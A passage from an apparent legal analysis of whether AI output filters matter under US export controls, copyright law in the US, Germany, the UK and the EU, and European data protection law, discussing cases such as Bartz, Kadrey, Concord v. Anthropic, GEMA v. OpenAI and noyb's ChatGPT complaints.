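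Section 734.17, the rule for putting encryption software online, is a closer comparison. Making controlled software available for download abroad is an export unless the provider takes "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". For some products, adequate precautions include checking whether the downloader has a foreign government's internet address, giving notice of the export controls and having the downloader confirm that the software isn't for a government. An official with a private internet connection could get past these checks by lying. Commerce accepts such weak checks partly because these products already qualify for a licence exception, so a failed check matters less.

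A similar safe harbour for AI answers could work for ordinary dual-use technology. BIS would have to list the subjects to block, specify how to test the filters and require companies to fix the failures they learn about. The list would be hard to write because one detailed enough to test against would also help adversaries work out where to look. For missile guidance, one leaked answer could do so much harm that a high average blocking rate would offer little reassurance, and the government would probably want to check users' identities too.

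Protecting the company from penalties would also make more sense than declaring that no export had happened. Unlike encrypted data, which is useless without the key, a leaked answer is readable as soon as it arrives. If the leak still counted as an export, the government could require the company to report it and fix the filter, and could pursue the person who extracted it.

### Did Commerce have the power to send the June letter?

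The government had tightened controls on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022, then added controls on the weights (numerical parameters) of the most advanced closed models in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule. The June letter went further than the rule because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, only answers to the questions they send to a model on somebody else's computers.

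Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither provision fits easily. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the rule so broadly. But Commerce has often used "is informed" letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

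It's also unclear whether a model is "technology". Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify the item. The EAR definition includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed.

Commerce's own record gives the most support to the objection that using a model remotely isn't an export. BIS issued advisory opinions on remote access to computing and software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website in June. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises the position as being that a company could let foreigners use software hosted on a US server, provided that they couldn't download it and didn't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. This helps a company that gives foreigners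 access to a chatbot, but it wouldn't help with the radar design, because the engineer received controlled technology.

Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm a power an agency may already have.

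Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. The comparison matters legally as well as politically, because a risk that many unrestricted models share is a weak reason to restrict one company's model.

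A court nearly had to decide part of this question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, DC on 23 June. It relied on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada, whose access now needed a licence. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the directive aside, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority.

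After Anthropic restored access, Legion dropped the case before any ruling. Legion's lawyers came from Spencer Fane, which also criticised the terms on which Lutnick lifted the controls, so that criticism isn't independent of the lawsuit. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of the lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court has decided that question, so the next company to receive such a letter would have to argue it from the beginning.

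### The November rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued on 16 November, is about computing power and doesn't settle whether an AI answer can be an illegal export. Since 19 November, a seller has needed a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries.

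BIS's summary contains no licence requirement for letting a foreigner use a chatbot, and nothing about what a model may answer. The new control also applies to the sale or transfer of the chips, so BIS didn't have to declare remote use an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access but doesn't entirely overturn it.

The rule does formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and delete the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce can still send "is informed" letters, so it could restrict another model the way it restricted Fable 5. In June, Mayer Brown had suggested a more open method, in which BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control that applies to every developer.

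## When do output filters decide a copyright case?

An output filter can decide a copyright case if the dispute is about what users receive. If the dispute is about copies the developer made earlier on its own computers, a filter may strengthen the developer's defence, but it can't undo the copying.

A developer might copy a song lyric from a website into its training data. During training, the model may memorise the lyric, which means retaining it in a form that lets someone reproduce it. If a user later asks for the words, the model may write them out. Lawyers usually divide this into two possible infringements, one in the training and one in the output, and courts disagree about whether the memorised lyric inside the model is also a copy. A filter acts only on the output, so it matters to the earlier steps only where the law considers the purpose of the copying or whom it harmed.

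Copyright law in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom doesn't require a company to have a working output filter in order to offer a model. But a company can take on that duty by promising a court that it will keep its filters working, as Anthropic did in a case about lyrics.

### Fair use and the text that users never saw

American developers mostly rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the work. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court applied these factors to AI training. Both ruled for the developer, and in both cases it mattered that the models gave users almost none of the authors' text.

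In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for copying their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the books almost word for word and could have reproduced them, but he still held that the training was fair use. Anthropic had put software between the models and the public to filter both requests and answers, and the authors didn't claim that an infringing copy had ever reached a user. Alsup compared this to Google Books, which limited how many snippets of a book one person could see so that people couldn't use the search tool to read the whole book.

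The absence of infringing outputs helped Anthropic on three of the four factors. It supported Alsup's view that the purpose of the copying was to create something new. It made copying whole books more reasonable, because he thought the amount that becomes available to the public matters more than the amount copied along the way. It also meant Claude wasn't giving readers a free substitute for the books.

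But Alsup did not have to decide how well the filter worked. The authors had conceded the point, so he wrote that the software ensured no infringing output got through, without citing any test. He added that infringing outputs would make this "a different case", which the authors could bring if such outputs appeared. The defence therefore depends on the filter continuing to work.

*Bartz* also left two technical questions open. Wiggin and Dana's *Bartz v. Anthropic* points out that the plaintiffs didn't challenge the text that the model produces before the filter removes it. If a model writes out a chapter and the filter then deletes it, somebody could argue that the company has already made an illegal copy. Filters may also need stored copies of protected works, such as lyrics, to compare with the output. Neither side asked Alsup to rule on any copies that Anthropic might have used for this.

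Output filters couldn't help Anthropic defend its copies of more than seven million books downloaded from pirate sites, because Alsup held that keeping them as a permanent library was a separate use and wasn't fair. Anthropic later settled for about $1.5 billion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the settlement covers only past liability for the pirated works, so it doesn't protect the company from claims about what Claude writes.

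### Fifty words of a novel

The same court had better evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), because both sides had tried to make the model reproduce text it was trained on. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had given the models extra training, which it called "mitigations", to stop them from memorising and repeating certain texts. Because the mitigations were part of the models, they were also in the copies that people downloaded, which a filter on Meta's servers would not have covered.

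Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data, but he couldn't get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert reached 50 in 60% of her tests on the Llama model most prone to repeating text, but she accepted that Llama couldn't reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books.

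The safeguard's leaks hardly mattered in this case because they were so short, though a 60% leak rate in tests would be alarming if the outputs were instructions for a weapon. Fifty words is about 0.06% of a 90,000-word novel. Chhabria noted that an appeals court had accepted Google Books even though users could see snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book, which would be 14,400 words of the same novel.

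The comparison is much less favorable to developers when the works are songs. Fifty words is 20% of a 250-word lyric, and may well include the chorus. A short extract can also count heavily if it is the heart of the work. So developers can't assume that a limit that protected Meta against novelists would protect them against music publishers.

Even a perfect filter might not be enough to establish fair use under Chhabria's reasoning. He described three ways training could harm the market for a work. The model could repeat the work, the author could lose licence fees for AI training, or people could use the model to produce a flood of competing works that don't copy anything. A filter prevents only the first. Chhabria rejected the second as a legal harm but thought the third would often defeat fair use. Meta won because these plaintiffs had presented no meaningful evidence of it. Alsup had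 dismissed the same concern, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. So the value of a filter in an American fair use case depends partly on which judge is right about competition.

Chhabria also explained that a developer who loses on fair use often won't have to stop, and may only have to pay for a licence. In the Fable 5 episode, by contrast, the government's objection took the model off the market within hours.

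A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had taken a position between those of the two judges. Its report on generative AI training, released in May 2025 in a "pre-publication" version, treats guardrails as one consideration among many. The Office thought the amount copied should count less against the developer if there are effective limits on the model's ability to output protected material. But it shared Chhabria's concern about competing works that aren't copies, and it thought a model's parameters might themselves be an infringing copy in some cases. The report doesn't bind courts. It gives no test for when a limit is "effective", so a developer can't use it to tell how much leakage is acceptable.

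### Anthropic's promise to the music publishers

Universal, Concord and ABKCO, three groups of music publishers, sued Anthropic in 2023. They alleged that it had copied their lyrics to train Claude and that Claude repeated them to users. They asked the court to order Anthropic, while the case was pending, to block the lyrics and to stop using them to train future models.

The two sides reached an agreement on the blocking part at the end of December 2024, and Judge Eumi Lee approved it a few days later. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to keep the guardrails already on its existing models and to apply consistent guardrails to new models and products. It can redesign the guardrails as long as they don't become materially less effective.

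If the publishers find that lyrics are getting through the filters, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate promptly, and the publishers must cooperate. Anthropic must reply in detail, saying either how and when it will fix the problem or plainly that it won't. If they still disagree, Lee can decide the dispute.

A single leaked chorus isn't automatically a breach, because Anthropic promised only to keep up its effort and answer complaints. The agreement's weakness is that it sets no blocking rate, so publishers who wanted to prove that the guardrails had deteriorated would need to know how well they worked in December 2024. But publishers can check the guardrails themselves by asking Claude for lyrics they own.

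The lyrics agreement is also fairer to Anthropic than the terms on which it got Fable 5 back, which don't guarantee a hearing. Under the agreement, Anthropic gets notice and a chance to fix the fault, and a judge hears both sides before ruling.

Lee refused the part of the request that concerned training in March 2025. According to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*, the publishers hadn't clearly defined which lyrics the order would cover, and the number kept growing. Anthropic said compliance would be "virtually impossible", and Lee agreed that the order would be hard to manage and enforce. The publishers also feared that Claude would credit songs to the wrong people or mix lyrics together, but those worries were mostly about outputs, and Lee found no evidence that the training itself had damaged anyone's reputation. The guardrails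 had presumably made it harder for the publishers to show they needed urgent help, although Lee left the question of fair use for later.

### Can leaked lyrics undo the training defence?

In March 2026, the publishers asked Lee for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts aren't in dispute. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they wanted Lee to hold that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training on them and in Claude's outputs, and that neither was fair use. This is close to the "different case" that Alsup had described, because the publishers say Claude's outputs contained copies of the lyrics.

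Anthropic filed its own motion for summary judgment in April. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises its arguments. The company relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* to defend its training. On the outputs, it argues that the person who prompts Claude is the infringer and that many of the disputed outputs came from prompts by the publishers' own agents. It also says it has long had guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them.

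The last point could also work against Anthropic. Stronger guardrails help show that the company takes the problem seriously and that lyrics are now unlikely to reach users. But the publishers can reply that the earlier guardrails must have needed strengthening, and copyright owners can sue over past outputs even if a new filter would block them today.

It also matters who wrote the prompts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers had appeared to acknowledge at an earlier hearing that they or their investigators wrote at least some of them. An investigator's prompt is good evidence that a filter can fail, but poor evidence of how often the public gets lyrics, which matters for judging whether Claude replaces licensed lyrics websites.

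Claude's records could provide a better answer. In July 2026, a judge ordered Anthropic to preserve a random sample of more than 500 million prompts and outputs, half from before 28 January and half from between then and 24 March (Mealey's, *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says*, 2026). Anthropic also had to keep records from the period that contained certain terms relevant to the case. A sample that large would reveal even rare failures. If one record in 100,000 contained a protected lyric, the sample would include about 5,000 such records.

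The publishers also use Claude's outputs to attack Anthropic's defence that training was fair use. Anthropic says it had no particular need for their lyrics. In their August filing, the publishers argue that this claim defeats fair use, and that the lyrics Claude produces show why Anthropic copied them (described in PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied in September that it needed essentially all publicly available web text and collected lyrics only as a by-product (summarised in PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text*, 2026).

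Alsup's reasoning helps both sides. He wrote that fair use is at its weakest when a company could have made its product without borrowing from a particular work, and that such borrowing needs an especially compelling justification. But he also accepted that a developer who needs an enormous amount of text doesn't have to prove that it needed each book. He found the copying reasonable partly because of the absence of infringing outputs, which the publishers dispute. If Lee follows him, a filter that lets infringing outputs through could weaken Anthropic's defence for the training as well as for the outputs.

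The summary judgment hearing was due in July, but the publishers had begun trying to withdraw their claims that Anthropic was responsible for users' infringements. Lee paused the case for 90 days and moved the hearing to 21 October, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026). She heard a full day of argument but didn't rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use, and that she suggested "mash-up" lyrics, which combine existing ones, might be too.

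Her eventual answer on mash-ups will affect what a filter has to catch. Software can find an exact verse quite easily by comparing strings of words. Recognising a new song that borrows scattered lines and rhymes is much harder, and a filter strict enough to do it would probably block many original lyrics too. If mash-ups are fair use, Anthropic can concentrate on near-verbatim copies.

Lee was less sympathetic at a later hearing. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. Her frustration is understandable, because a verbatim lyric given to a user, a mash-up and a lyric extracted by an investigator may each need a different analysis. Soon afterwards, a judge dismissed claims that Anthropic and its chief executive had copied lyrics from over 20,000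 songs, but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

### When the copy is inside the model

A German court has gone much further than the American ones. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law.

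The judges compared the training data with the chatbot's answers and concluded that the lyrics must be in the parameters of OpenAI's models. The lyrics had been in the training data, and the chatbot produced recognisable versions of them in response to very simple requests. The texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, but learn patterns from the whole of their training data and produce an answer only when a user asks for one. To the judges, it didn't matter that the parameters are numbers spread across the model and that nobody can point to the place where a song is stored.

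German law has specific copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. One of them, for text and data mining, allows people to copy works in order to analyse them. The court accepted that this exception could cover copying a lyric into a training dataset. But it found that retaining the whole lyric in a model goes beyond analysis, and that the songwriter loses control of the work without getting paid.

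If the lyric inside the model is an unlawful copy, a filter can't cure the infringement, because the copy is still there when the chatbot refuses to recite it. A pirated film on a company's server is likewise still pirated when nobody is allowed to watch it. To remove the copy, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the lyrics or find a reliable way to remove them from the trained model. It could instead get a licence, which is what GEMA wants AI companies to do.

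However, a filter would make the infringement harder to prove. GEMA demonstrated the memorisation by asking the chatbot for the songs. If OpenAI had blocked those requests, GEMA would have needed access to the unfiltered model or other technical evidence. A developer in Germany with a good filter could therefore avoid a lawsuit over an infringing model, at least until somebody got past the filter.

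In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed much the same fact, that Claude's models contained compressed copies of the books, but he held that those copies were part of a transformative use. The Munich judges had no comparable defence to apply. So two companies with the same model and the same filter could get opposite results in California and Munich, without either court being wrong about the technology.

The court also held that the outputs infringed copyright and that OpenAI was responsible for them, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and trained the models, while the users had done little more than name a song. Under this reasoning, the result might differ if a user spent an hour manipulating a model that normally refuses, but the court didn't need to decide that.

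Adding a filter after a complaint doesn't usually end a German case about outputs either. Once a company has infringed, German courts presume that it may do so again, even if it has stopped. To rebut that presumption, the company normally has to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition. Signing is a difficult choice for a developer with an imperfect filter, because it would expose the developer to a penalty for each lyric that gets through.

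OpenAI appealed the Munich ruling, so it isn't final. GEMA has also sued Suno, a US company whose model generates complete songs, in the same court. GEMA says Suno's outputs closely resemble well-known recordings, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". Filtering is likely to be harder for Suno than for a chatbot, because two tunes can be recognisably the same even if they differ in key, tempo and instruments.

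### How blocked prompts shortened a British case

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had complained about both the training and the outputs, but it dropped the training claim during the trial because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

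Getty dropped its copyright claim over the outputs as well. Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced infringing pictures, which gave Getty most of what it could have won through an injunction. This is probably the clearest example of a filter ending a copyright claim, but the court never decided whether the pictures infringed Getty's rights or whether the block worked.

Blocking particular prompts is a weak technical safeguard. Users can describe the same photograph in other words, and a block on Stability's own service doesn't affect copies of Stable Diffusion that people run on their own computers. Blocking was enough in this case because Getty had based its claim on specific examples. A claimant who sought an order against a whole class of outputs, or who mainly wanted compensation for past infringement, would have less reason to drop the claim.

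The rest of the copyright case was about the model itself. Getty argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making Stable Diffusion available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one, because the model doesn't store or reproduce the photographs used to train it. Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim over some early images that contained versions of its watermarks.

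The London and Munich rulings may differ partly because the courts had different evidence. GEMA had shown that the model could reproduce particular lyrics, while Smith decided the London case on the basis that the model didn't contain the photographs. Models tend to memorise texts that appear many times in their training data, as popular lyrics do, and most stock photographs appear far less often. Smith's reasoning would be harder to apply to a model that could reproduce a specific photograph on request. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

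### What the European Union asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. A developer that signs the code's copyright chapter commits to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. It also has to forbid infringing uses in its terms or, if the model is open source, warn users about them in the documentation.

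The commitment on safeguards applies whether the developer puts the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. That makes sense, because a small business that builds an app on another company's model may not know which texts the model has memorised. The chapter also requires developers to name a contact for rightsholders' complaints and to handle them fairly and within a reasonable time. This resembles the procedure that Anthropic agreed with the music publishers, except that there is no judge to resolve disputes that remain.

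Signing is voluntary, so the Code encourages filters but doesn't make them a condition of selling a model in Europe. A developer can use other means to show that it complies with the AI Act. Following the Code also doesn't protect a developer from copyright claims, so one with all the safeguards the Code describes could still lose in Munich over the lyrics inside its model.

In 2025, a Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, to settle some of these questions in *Like Company v. Google* (case C-250/25). Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, had sued Google after its chatbot summarised one of the publisher's articles. The Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot counts as reproducing the works it learns from, and whether the exception for text and data mining applies. It also asked whether a chatbot's operator is responsible when a user's request leads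 the chatbot to display text that matches a publisher's article.

The answers could determine how much output filters matter in European copyright cases. If training can infringe copyright and the exception doesn't apply, developers will need licences however well they control outputs. If the exception does apply, most of the remaining disputes will be about what chatbots display, so filters will matter much more. The length of the matching text will also matter, because EU law gives press publishers no special right over individual words or "very short extracts". A filter for news articles would need a maximum length for such extracts, which the legislation doesn't specify.

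## Can blocking personal data in outputs make a model lawful under privacy law?

Blocking personal data in a model's outputs can help make the model lawful in Europe, but it usually isn't enough on its own. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers storing personal data as well as disclosing it. If a trained model contains personal data, a company needs a legal basis for keeping and running the model, even when a filter stops every user from seeing that data. People may also be able to require the company to correct or erase their personal data in the model.

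If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR still applies to the training, to what users type and to answers about real people, but nobody can demand changes to the model itself. The right to demand such changes therefore depends on whether information that exists in a model only as numbers counts as being "in" it. The Munich lyrics case raised a similar question.

### The test for an anonymous model

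In September 2024, the Irish privacy regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers that models designed to give out information about people in their training data, such as a voice generator tuned to mimic one person, can never be anonymous. It wants regulators to assess other models case by case, because their parameters may have "absorbed" personal data that somebody can extract.

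For such a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of each of these events has to be "insignificant":

- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider every means of getting personal data from the model that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. "Anyone else" includes people who aren't supposed to have the model.

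The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", but the likelihood of exposure has to be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average isn't enough. If a developer trains a model on data about 100 million people and each has a one-in-a-million chance of exposure, about 100 people would still be exposed. The risk is also uneven, since unusual records are easier to trace to one person.

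An output filter affects only the second likelihood. The EDPB acknowledges that measures on outputs may make it harder to get personal data through queries without making direct extraction any harder. For a model that stays on the company's servers, the remaining risk comes mainly from employees and from thieves who copy the parameters. For an open-weight model, it comes from anyone who downloads it. To reduce that risk, a developer has to act earlier. It can choose sources with less personal data, remove such data before training, or use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model.

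The EDPB also lists attacks that a developer might test against. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from patients at an addiction clinic, a successful attack can reveal that the person was a patient there, but a filter that looks for names and phone numbers would find nothing to block. Other attacks on the list infer an unknown fact about a person, make the model repeat its training data or reconstruct that data from the model's behaviour. The EDPB warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. It accepts that a model open only to employees may need different testing from a public one.

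A regulator may ask for a lot of paperwork to check a claim of anonymity. The EDPB's list includes:

- the company's risk assessments and any advice from its data protection officer
- the measures it took for each source of training data
- the ratio of training data to parameters
- reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results
- what it told deployers about the remaining risks.

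If the regulator can't confirm that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company breached the GDPR's accountability duty, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

### What a filter adds when the model isn't anonymous

Many developers would struggle to pass this test, but a model that contains personal data isn't automatically illegal. A company can rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. To do so, it must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. The interests and rights of the people concerned must also not override the company's interest.

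Filters matter mostly in that final balancing. The EDPB lists output filters and controls against deepfakes among the measures that can reduce the impact on people. But measures that the GDPR already requires don't count in a company's favour. A filter also does little for a company that fails the necessity step. If a developer could have built the same model with far less personal data, filtering the outputs doesn't make the extra data necessary. A filter is therefore one factor in the decision, and no GDPR provision makes a working filter sufficient for deployment.

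The filter may matter again if the original training was unlawful. Regulators can fine the developer, order it to erase some or all of the training data or, if that is proportionate, order it to delete the model. What this means for later use depends on whether the model still contains personal data:

| Situation | Effect of unlawful training, in the EDPB's view |
|---|---|
| The developer deploys a model that contains personal data | It may make the deployment unlawful too, depending on the case |
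| Another company deploys such a model | That company should have checked how the developer trained it, and can't ignore a ruling against the developer |
| The developer has made the model anonymous | It shouldn't affect later use of the model |

When another company deploys the model, regulators should consider any filters that the developer built in and the deployer can't get around. This seems sensible, because a deployer who can't reach the data can do less harm with it. But such a filter is only one factor to weigh, while real anonymity would take the model outside the GDPR. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* points out that a deployer can check how the model was trained only with considerable effort, so a small business would probably have to trust the developer's documents.

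### Hamburg's opposite view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. The argument is based partly on how models handle text. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts the numerical relationships between such fragments. The regulator argues that neither the fragments nor the relationships identify anybody, unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number.

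This argument would wrongly imply that a text file can't contain personal data, because single letters don't identify anyone either. Hamburg replies that a model isn't like an encrypted file, because no key can restore the whole training set. That is true, but someone who wants one woman's address doesn't need the whole training set. The EDPB argues more convincingly that information can relate to a person however it is encoded.

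Under EU case law, data isn't personal if identifying someone would take disproportionate effort or illegal means. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information also doubts that attacks on models can identify people without either. It gives little weight to a 2023 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues, whose attack on ChatGPT cost about $200 in queries, because that figure leaves out the researchers' time and the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of text. But mainly scientists need that comparison, to prove memorisation, since a stalker can check a phone number by calling it. About 17% of the outputs tested in the study contained memorised personal data, but that rate comes from an attack on an early ChatGPT model, so it doesn't show how often current models leak data in ordinary use.

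*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position between the two. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, and considers whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt in a given application. On this view, the same model might contain personal data when it runs a public chatbot, but not when it only sorts a company's invoices. This would give a filter more legal weight than the EDPB does, at least where users can't access the underlying model.

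Under Hamburg's view, deployers could store a model without any GDPR duties, and a developer's unlawful training wouldn't affect their right to use it. They would still have GDPR duties for personal data in inputs and outputs. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information advises a company that runs its own model to add filters to those the developer supplies.

### Blocking, erasing and correcting

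The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in some circumstances, to have data erased. A filter can stop a chatbot from repeating a false statement, which may be what the person cares about most, but it is much less certain that filtering satisfies either right.

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. It said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as ones containing his name, but that this would block everything about him.

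Blocking an output is a poor substitute for correcting it. A chatbot that refuses to answer doesn't give the right birthday, and a politician or an actor might prefer one wrong date to disappearing from its answers altogether. A block on a name can also affect other people who share it. Blocking is closer to erasure, especially if Hamburg's data protection authority is right that the right to erasure covers only inputs and outputs. But if the model itself contains the data, blocking doesn't remove it.

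The second complaint concerned a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number of sons.

OpenAI later released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web, and it stopped calling him a murderer. But noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that this wasn't enough, because the GDPR applies to data inside a system just as much as to data that users see, so a company can't simply hide false information. It also says that nobody can be sure of erasing the output completely without retraining the whole model.

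There may have been nothing to erase, however. ChatGPT probably made up the murder story word by word rather than retrieving a stored record, in which case a search of the parameters might find nothing. In its complaint, noyb (2025) asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. Fine-tuning changes how a model tends to answer but doesn't guarantee that information is gone. The remedy noyb requested is therefore closer to a refusal safeguard than its public argument suggests.

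A false answer can still be personal data. Jansen says in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the answer appears factual or fictional. The murder story named a real man, got details of his family right and read like a news report, so it should count as personal data.

No regulator is known to have decided either complaint. Austria's authority passed the first to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in late 2025. Norway's authority also passed the second to Ireland, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly did sales work and didn't control the model. noyb still listed that case as pending about 20 months after filing it.

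In 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes the settlement. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index of people, and that searching for a specific identifier, such as an email address, wouldn't find every mention of someone. It found no instance of the person's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs.

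That promise does nothing about existing models. The Data Protection Commission treated the complaint as settled after the person didn't reply to its letter, and it didn't rule on whether OpenAI's offer was enough. Its survey of five years of AI supervision, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has separate sections on the legal basis for AI and the right to object, but none on accuracy or erasure.

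### How Italy stopped ChatGPT and let it return

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, acted much faster. On 30 March 2023, ten days after ChatGPT suffered a data breach, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). According to Mondaq, the regulator also objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data and no proper age checks, and that its chatbot sometimes gave wrong information about people. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

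On 11 April, the regulator agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by 30 April. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out some of these, including age restrictions and a public information campaign. Gizmodo's *Italy says ChatGPT must allow users to correct inaccurate personal information* (2023) reports that OpenAI also had to let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and correct or delete false statements about themselves.

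OpenAI had to give people a way to act on false outputs, and blocking was one of the few tools it had, but none of the reported conditions required ChatGPT to refuse a particular kind of question or achieve a particular blocking rate. By the time the service returned, OpenAI had introduced a way for people to have information they considered inaccurate erased, and forms for opting out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI didn't promise to correct the information. The Italian conditions were still much clearer than the ones on which Fable 5 returned, because OpenAI had a published list of what it had to do and by when.

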